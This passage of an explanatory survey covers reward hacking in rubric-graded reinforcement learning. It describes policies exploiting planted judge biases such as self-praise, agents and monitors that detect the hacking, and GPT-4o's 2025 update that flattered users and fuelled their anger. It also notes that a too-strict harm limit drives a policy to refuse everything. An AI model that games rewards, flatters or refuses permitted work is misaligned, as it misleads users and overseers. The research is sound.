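| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm or polite closing | Never | – |
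| HealthBench | Fixed layout | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps; a ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. Policies found a bias sooner when the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. When it appeared mainly in bad answers, as self-praise did, ordinary training worked against it at first. The pattern is fairly regular, but there were only six runs.

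Wang, Hao and colleagues think the policy didn't exploit the two remaining biases because the features were too rare. A policy can only learn from a bonus that it sometimes receives, and few people end a reply to a formatting instruction with good wishes. The team didn't test this explanation by training longer, so a bias that does no harm in one run may still do harm in a longer one.

Some biases did more damage than others. Ordinary training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the set phrase planted raised it only to 44.4, and with the polite closing only to 43.2. Training with self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On the instruction task, all three exploited biases left the policy worse than before training.

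### Finding the bias in the training log

The team tested whether a language-model agent could find the start of hacking from the training log alone. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean reward or the bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, and narrowed down the step at which the change began. Its best version found hacking in all six runs and missed the start by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed layout, which spread so gradually that any starting step is somewhat arbitrary. Each run of the agent cost about five cents.

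General coding agents also detected the hacking but were less accurate about when it began. One placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench about 300 steps too early. Simpler monitors, which were given a few answers from one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving them the score didn't help. One friendly closing line looks harmless, and a reader can see the problem only by comparing it with earlier answers and finding that nearly every reply now ends that way.

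The reported tests cover only the six runs in which hacking occurred. Testing the agent on the two runs without hacking would have shown whether it raises false alarms, which a developer would need to know before stopping an expensive run in response to an alarm. The planted features are also easy to spot in text. Padding with true but unnecessary facts, as in the Scale AI study, would probably be harder to detect.

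### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalisation gap. It measures how far the policy's ordinary behaviour is from its behaviour when it can read the rubric. At each checkpoint, the team puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The policy then computes how probable those same answers are with the rubric and without it:

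$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$. If $\ell$ is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. A gap of −0.1 would raise that to 90%. As training teaches the policy to do unprompted what the rubric would have told it to do, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy starts learning the judge's quirks instead, the gap should stop closing.

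The method depends on answers written with the rubric being good, at least by the rubric's standards, and they were. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. This isn't surprising, since a rubric that mentions 150 mEq already contains most of the answer.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. In the weak-judge medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at the smallest gap lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's reward, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gain is small, but the gap is cheap to measure, and many teams can't afford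 to have three frontier models grade every checkpoint.

The gap can be used to detect only judge error. It compares the policy's answers with ones written to satisfy the rubric, so padding answers to cover more criteria will also close it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though the panel, which judged without the rubric, rated the final answers a full point below the original model's.

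## Safe RLHF, GPT-4o and grouped rubrics: how criteria are combined

The wrong answer can get the highest total even if a rubric lists the right criteria and the judge checks them accurately. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why their sourdough won't rise. One reply is "Your starter is dead, you halfwit. Feed it twice a day for a week and keep it somewhere warm." Another is "It could be the starter, or possibly the temperature, and some bakers find that feeding helps." The developer cares most about clear answers, so they give clarity a weight of 0.5, appropriateness 0.3 and freedom from toxicity 0.2.

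| Reply | Clarity | Appropriateness | Freedom from toxicity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but insulting | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Polite but vague | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The insulting reply wins because it gains 0.30 from its lead in clarity and loses only 0.24 from its lower scores on the other two criteria. Researchers call it compensation when a good score on one criterion makes up for a bad score on another.

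The polite reply would win if toxicity's weight rose above 0.25 and the other two weights kept their proportions. But if the insult were milder and scored 0.7 for freedom from toxicity, toxicity would need more than half the total weight. In any weighted sum, a large enough gain in clarity can always offset a small enough insult. Setting the weights separately for each prompt, as ArmoRM's gate does, changes how large that gain must be but still allows clarity to offset the insult.

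Training makes such trades more common because a weighted sum gives a fixed reward for meeting each criterion, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical example in which a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water receive the same reward. The decision requires clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while almost any model can add the reminder. A policy that maximises the total will therefore learn to add reminders first.

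### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

One alternative is to take harm out of the sum and set a limit on it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Their annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Asking the two questions separately also raised agreement between annotators, from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

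The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss, and a separate cost model whose score rises with harm. For a pair of answers, the cost model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log\sigma(s_w C_w) - \log\sigma(s_l C_l).$$

$C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful answer and $C_l$ the cost of the less harmful one. Each $s$ is +1 if annotators labelled that answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

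Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −1. The loss is 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the loss to 2.18, because the safe answer now has a positive cost. The labels therefore give the cost model a fixed zero, which is needed to set a limit on cost and which an ordinary Bradley–Terry score lacks.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

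$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. With $d = 0.5$, the average cost must be −0.5 or lower. To train under this limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on harm that changes during training:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda J_C\big].$$

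*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also handle images, spells out an update rule for the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k J_C.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, an average cost 0.5 above the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.05, and one 0.5 below the limit lowers it to 0.95. The weight on harm grows as long as the policy's average cost exceeds the limit, and shrinks when the average cost is below it.

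Dai and colleagues ran the process three times. In each round they collected new answers and labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, it would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

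These gains reflect both the new data and the multiplier. To test the multiplier, the team trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with seven fixed values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very low and very high values improved one quality but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as Safe RLHF.

In theory, the right fixed weight should work as well as the multiplier $\lambda$, because at any moment Safe RLHF also trains on a weighted sum, with $\lambda$ as the weight. If training found the best possible policy under a KL penalty, fixing the weight at the final $\lambda$ would lead to the same policy. The multiplier therefore helps by finding a suitable weight automatically, and perhaps by adjusting it during training. A fixed weight of 1.5 or 3, which the team didn't test, might have closed some of the gap.

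### What an average limit allows

A limit on the average cost still permits some very harmful answers. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Harmless replies about baking can offset dangerous replies about something else. The limit also applies only to the predicted cost, and in the second and third rounds the cost model gave about 15% of test answers a cost with the wrong sign. A policy can therefore stay within the limit by producing harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

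*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods, by Chittepu and colleagues, meant to make the limit stricter. One replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. The other constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that many low-cost answers can't offset a few extreme ones.

### GPT-4o: a new reward weakens an old one

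On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company attributed the problem partly to how it had combined its rewards.

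The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

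Changing the weights in a combined reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the older reward scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. If user feedback has 30% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.10. At 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.10, so the policy learns to flatter even though the older reward's scores haven't changed.

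OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the good metrics and user response. The user trial was a weak check because users' approval was also part of the reward, and people who enjoy flattery during training will probably enjoy it in a trial too.

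Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try models early.

The post doesn't give the weight of the new reward or any older one, and doesn't report a training run without the user feedback. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings rather than the other changes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

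### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, proposes ProRubric, a different remedy for compensation. It groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

ProRubric first measured the damage from combining criteria in a weighted sum. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO and graded the model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' consensus criteria, which were kept out of training. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

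The incentive was visible before training. The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how many points each edit added to the reward:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

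Paraphrasing an answer changed each reward by about one point, so deleting the key advice changed the weighted-sum reward no more than rewording did. A developer can run this kind of test before training a policy.

In ProRubric's formula, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their total weight, with negative weights counted as positive:

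$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

In an invented rubric for a question about a baby with a fever, the answer should ask the baby's age (weight 3), say when to seek urgent care (5), suggest fluids (1) and suggest light clothing (1). An answer that omits only the urgent-care advice scores 5/10 under a weighted sum. If age and urgent care form one group, the home-care tips form another, and a group earns points only when all its criteria are met, the same answer scores 2/10.

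Grouping also makes the reward favour improving the criterion that the policy meets less often. Suppose the policy asks the baby's age 90% of the time and explains when to seek urgent care 20% of the time, and the two are independent. It completes the group, by doing both, 18% of the time. Raising the urgent-care rate by ten percentage points increases that to 27%, while raising the age rate by ten points increases it only to 20%.

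Before training, a language model sorts each rubric into two to five groups and rewrites each group as one description. Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence describing a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The judge then gives one verdict per group. The groups' scores are still added up, so a high score in one group can compensate for a low score in another.

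### How much grouping recovers

The team compared several rewards on the same medical prompts. The figures for trained policies are averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, reweighted rubric | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
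| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, so the way the scores were combined caused part of the loss. Shorter answers and different weights recovered almost nothing. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

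It probably didn't cause all of it, since even ProRubric's policy ended 17 points below the untrained model and wrote answers more than three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues, who had seen a similar reversal, blamed faults that their rubrics didn't mention. Both explanations fit these results, especially since ProRubric's failure clauses add some of the missing faults to the rubric.

The strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential either, since partial credit worked about as well. So did asking the judge for one rating of the whole checklist, which needs no grouping. In medicine, it helped to stop rewarding each criterion separately. In science, where criteria often require a full derivation, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the overall rating and plain grouping recovered at most 3.2.

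In medicine, a simpler method did better than ProRubric: fine-tuning the same small model on example answers, without any reward. This brought appropriateness to 66.3 and scored 35.1 on HealthBench, compared with ProRubric's 34.7. However, it lowered accuracy on the medical exam questions in MedQA by 5.7 points, while ProRubric lowered it by 0.1. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ProRubric scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum.

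The effect of a weighted sum also varies by field. In a comparison across four fields, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The team can't yet explain the rise. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced all these scores, and no clinicians graded the trained policies' answers.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the weighted sum but removed a random share of the criteria at each training step. With $m_k$ equal to 1 if the step keeps criterion $k$ and 0 if it drops it, and $s_k$ the judge's verdict, the reward is

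$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric because GRPO compares them with one another. The reduced rubric keeps at least three criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the score only on steps whose rubric includes that criterion.

On average, dropout leaves the direction of the reward unchanged. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 10 points, one through a single criterion worth 10 and the other through ten criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers keep an average lead of 5. The lead from the single criterion is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the lead from ten criteria has a standard deviation of 1.6. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal for doing better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as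 an intuition rather than a proven explanation.

They trained policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested them on different benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the reference score. The table gives the average of this score over training steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
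|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in nearly every setting, but mostly by slowing a decline. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy without dropout peaked at 67.5 around step 200 and then lost 21.5 points. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a policy about ten points better than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a team that can't afford a reference judge for deciding when to stop.

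Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward clear organisation, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the reference score further at every model size in both subjects.

### Weights that follow the policy's mistakes

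Yang and colleagues also tested a method that does the opposite of dropout, giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. Its late average on HealthBench-Hard was 27.0, below the 28.2 for fixed weights. They suspect that it put the most pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

*MetaRubric*, published in October 2026, combines another way of changing the weights with a stricter check on each criterion. To measure how often judges credit missing content, the researchers took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited and deleted everything that met the relevant criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

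Their judge therefore gives three scores per criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. If they are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the criterion gets 0.2. An average would give 0.63, letting a high score for satisfying the criterion make up for missing content.

After each stage of training, the system raises the weights of the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most:

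$$w_k = \omega_h e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar L).$$

Here $\omega_h$ is a base weight for the criterion's importance, $L_g$ is the failure rate for its group, $\bar L$ is the average failure rate, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 0.5$, a group with a 60% failure rate gains about 10% in weight when the average is 40%. Limits on the adjustment stop optional criteria from outweighing essential ones of the same kind. The system also rewrites vague criteria between stages.

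MetaRubric raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, to 76.8%, compared with 70.0% for ordinary GRPO. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 76.6% with a fixed rubric. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 13.02 with MetaRubric, 10.56 with ordinary GRPO and 13.28 with Dr. GRPO, another variant. Changing the training algorithm alone therefore achieved about as much as MetaRubric in these two cases. Each setting was run only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

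A new policy trained from the start on MetaRubric's final rubric scored only 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, lower than ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. The final rubric was apparently not better in general, and MetaRubric's benefit may come from matching the weights to what the policy gets wrong at each stage.

### Normalising each criterion separately

Even a well-chosen weighted sum loses information in GRPO's next step. GRPO divides each answer's lead over the group's average by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training favours or discourages that answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each criterion before adding the results:

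$$A = \frac{r_1 - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + \frac{r_2 - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}.$$

A further normalisation over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of criteria.

Suppose a policy writes 16 replies, and a judge marks each one 1 or 0 for clarity and 1 or 0 for freedom from toxicity. Eight are clear, and one of those eight is insulting. The table leaves out the batch step.

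| Kind of reply | Number | Clarity | Freedom from toxicity | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and polite | 7 | 1 | 1 | +1.10 | +1.22 |
| Unclear and polite | 8 | 0 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Clear and insulting | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

The plain sum penalises an insult as much as a muddled sentence. GDPO penalises the insult far more, but only because insults are rare in this group. It would penalise a missing full stop just as heavily if that were a criterion and equally rare.

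Separate normalisation doesn't break every tie either, so an insulting answer and an unclear one can still receive the same advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which two meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second. GDPO gives each answer a non-zero advantage on each criterion, but the two advantages cancel when added. All three answers therefore end up with zero, although Liu, Dong and colleagues say their advantages would be non-zero.

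In tests, GDPO usually worked somewhat better than GRPO. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to use software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the output was correctly formatted 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with a reward for short answers, GDPO gave higher accuracy on three of five mathematics benchmarks. None of the tests involved toxicity or clarity.

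The mathematics runs also showed that weights can fail to set priorities. Policies learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, at first by sacrificing correctness, because shortness was easier to learn. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points on the AIME competition problems. A conditional reward, which counts length only if the answer is correct, worked better. With GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could use the same method to reward clarity only in answers that pass a toxicity check.

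*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* combines separate rescaling with a similar condition. For each criterion, it stretches the scores within a group of answers. If all the answers pass, scores from 0.92 to 0.98 are stretched to between 0.5 and 1, so small differences count. If all fail, the best answer gets at most 0.5. An answer's reward then drops to zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

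The two steps can interact badly. If an answer scores 0.92 on two essential criteria and every other answer scores slightly higher, stretching lowers both of its scores to 0.5. The rule then treats both criteria as partly met and gives the answer no reward. The full method still averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 image-and-text benchmarks with three training sets, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for a reward that checked only the final answer. The method also changed how the judge worked, so we can't tell from these averages how much the rescaling contributed.

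### What each rule costs

Strict groups can leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If a reply had to be clear, appropriate and non-toxic to earn any reward, both sourdough replies would get zero, and training couldn't favour the polite one. Suppose a policy meets each criterion 60% of the time, independently. It meets every criterion in a group of two 36% of the time, and in a group of five only 8% of the time. With eight answers per prompt, the chance that all eight fail is about 3% for the group of two and 52% for the group of five. A policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from a set of answers that all get the same reward. In a ProRubric experiment that merged each rubric into a single group, about two-thirds of the sampled sets of answers had identical rewards.

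A limit on harm needs safety labels and a threshold that someone has to choose. If the threshold is too strict for the policy to reach, $\lambda$ keeps rising until harm outweighs everything else, and the policy scores best by refusing every request. If the threshold is too loose, the policy meets it early and $\lambda$ shrinks, so further training does little to make the policy safer.

Normalising each criterion separately magnifies the judge's rare mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks one reply as toxic in a group of 16 polite replies, that reply gets an advantage of −3.75 on the toxicity criterion, the same as a real insult would get. If all 16 replies are insulting, the toxicity criterion gives no signal.

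Dropout has to leave enough criteria to describe a good answer. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria left the reference score half a point below the ordinary run's late in training. The method also treats all criteria alike, so if it drops the toxicity criterion on half the steps, insults aren't penalized on those steps. A developer could keep that criterion in at every step, but the policy would then have a fixed target to exploit.

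## Image generation: scores for beauty and for matching the prompt

An image generator's output needs at least two scores, one for beauty and one for matching the prompt, because a beautiful picture can show the wrong thing. For example, a user who asks for a handbag to the left of a toaster could get an attractive photograph of the handbag alone, or a drab picture that shows both objects as requested. Some scorers predict which pictures people would prefer, while others detect the requested objects or answer questions about the image.

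### How image scorers work

HPS (Human Preference Score), PickScore and ImageReward predict which images people prefer. HPS and PickScore start from CLIP, a model that turns an image and a text into two vectors, which point in similar directions if the text describes the image. Developers fine-tune CLIP on pairs of images in which a person has marked the better one, until the chosen image's vector is usually closer to the prompt's. ImageReward starts from a similar model, BLIP, and compares image and text features in more detail. All three return one number that combines beauty and fit to the prompt. The Aesthetic Score, which a small network predicts from CLIP's image features, covers only beauty.

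A newer version, HPSv3, uses a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such scorers agree with people's choices on four test sets. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does the same on MMRB2, a benchmark of expert choices between images from recent generators. Random guessing would agree with people's choices 50% of the time.

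| Scorer | Average of four test sets | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.3% | 53.0% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 57.4% |
| HPSv2 | 70.1% | 54.6% |
| HPSv3 | 74.8% | 59.4% |

All four score 12 to 16 points lower on MMRB2. Distribution shift probably explains part of the drop, though choosing between two good images is also harder.

A detector such as Grounding DINO searches a picture for objects named in text. Used as a reward, it gives a higher score when the requested objects are present. It can check for a handbag and a toaster, but it does not measure whether the picture is attractive.

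A vision-language model can answer a question such as "Does this image match the prompt?" The image's score is the probability the model gives to "yes", so a doubtful match can get 0.6 instead of a pass or fail. One such scorer, fine-tuned to judge prompt match, is called ORM (outcome reward model).

### Clarity, appropriateness and toxicity in a picture

The usual criteria change meaning when the output is an image. Kao and colleagues give their vision-language model a written list of qualities to consider when it explains why a person preferred one image to another. The list defines clarity as sharpness, visibility and a lack of blur or defects, so a sharp picture counts as clear even if the scene is confusing. Nothing on the list corresponds exactly to appropriateness, but the closest items are a match with the requested subject, style and setting, and "reasonableness", the absence of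 biological, physical or logical errors.

For images, the criterion that corresponds to toxicity is safety, which the list defines as the absence of political, violent, adult or otherwise inappropriate content. A cartoon of a president is unsafe by that definition, so a newspaper would need a different list.

A vision-language model can score safety the same way it scores prompt match, by answering a question about the image, in this case about violent or sexual content. LLaVA-Reward, a vision-language scorer trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, has a separate safety score. If a single preference score is the only reward, a gory image can still score well because its lighting is attractive. A separate safety score lets a developer set a limit on harm, as Safe RLHF does for text.

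### Four rewards for the same generator

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested how training with these scorers affects an image generator. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps per run. The reward was HPSv2, the Grounding DINO detector, the prompt-match scorer ORM, or HPSv2 plus the detector. The table describes the version of Janus-Pro with 1 billion parameters.

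| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Detector, prompt match | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the object |
| Prompt match | Prompt match | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the object |
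| HPS + detector | HPS and detector, moderately | – | Still oversaturated |

The HPS run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. PickScore and two other scores not used in training did not rise steadily in any run.

All four runs also produced malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The detector limited the loss of requested objects caused by HPS, but the combined reward was only a partial remedy, in part because neither score reliably penalised deformed objects. If both scorers rate a bent racket as highly as a straight one, any weighted sum of their scores will too. The pictures also stayed oversaturated because most of the gain still came from HPS.

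In the team's later tests of the small model on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates images, all four runs scored higher than the untrained model for realism, beauty and consistency with the prompt. Even the HPS run raised realism from 0.3550 to 0.4515. The untrained model was apparently so weak that a flawed reward could still improve it.

Reward hacking is clearer in the 7-billion-parameter version. Training it on HPS raised the aesthetic rating from 0.5528 to 0.6530 but lowered realism from 0.5470 to 0.4745 and consistency from 0.4340 to 0.4160.

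### Which scorers notice a deformed object

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to measure this blind spot directly. Each pair contained two images for the same prompt, one that people had marked as free of visible defects and one they had marked as defective. A scorer got 1 point for rating the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for rating the defective image higher.

| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
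|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Prompt match (ORM) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, the accuracy of random guessing varies by about 3.5 points, so HPS did no better than guessing. The aesthetic score did worse, as it tended to be higher for the defective image.

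The detector scored 0.58 for a different reason. It gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, but in the other 59 it preferred the right image 46 times. Its reward therefore seldom pushes a generator towards defects, but usually doesn't push it away from them either.

ImageReward was the best of the existing scorers here, although it came last of the four in the earlier comparison with people's choices. A scorer's general accuracy evidently does not reliably predict how well it detects defects.

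### A separate score for defects

The last row of the table is the team's own scorer, ArtifactReward. They built it from about 200 labelled images without training a model. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers whether an image contains unrealistic defects, and the score is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the score is 0.75.

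The team optimised only the wording of the question. They began with a one-line question about defects that look unrealistic. In each round, a language model received examples mislabelled with the current wording, suggested causes for the errors, and rewrote the question. The search kept the versions that gave the highest probability to the correct labels. One final version tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

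In one pair of images for a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave the clean image 0.329 and the defective one 0.336. The detector and the prompt-match scorer each gave both images the same score. ArtifactReward gave the clean image 0.75 and the defective one 0.27.

Hong and colleagues then added this score to each of the four rewards and trained the small model again. GPT-4o's ratings on WISE changed as follows.

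| Reward | Realism, without → with ArtifactReward | Aesthetic rating, without → with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.4515 → 0.5760 | 0.6115 → 0.5470 |
| Detector | 0.4100 → 0.5550 | 0.4395 → 0.5065 |
| Prompt match | 0.4750 → 0.5600 | 0.5060 → 0.5095 |
| HPS + detector | 0.4805 → 0.5765 | 0.5960 → 0.5210 |

Beauty scores fell only when HPS was part of the reward, probably because HPS had been raising them through exaggerated colour, which ArtifactReward discouraged. WISE's total score weights consistency at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and beauty at 0.1, so the drop in beauty hardly affects it. A team making posters might give beauty more weight and prefer the original HPS run.

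What a score covers seems to matter more than the number of scores. T2I-R1, an earlier method that combines four scorers, reached 0.4945 for realism, well below the 0.5760 for HPS with ArtifactReward.

The accuracy of 0.80 is less certain, because Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 test pairs are separate from the 200 or so images used to tune the question. Suppose half the pairs contained tuning images and ArtifactReward got 95% of those right. Its accuracy on the rest could then be only about 65%, slightly below ImageReward's score, and it would still reach 0.80 overall.

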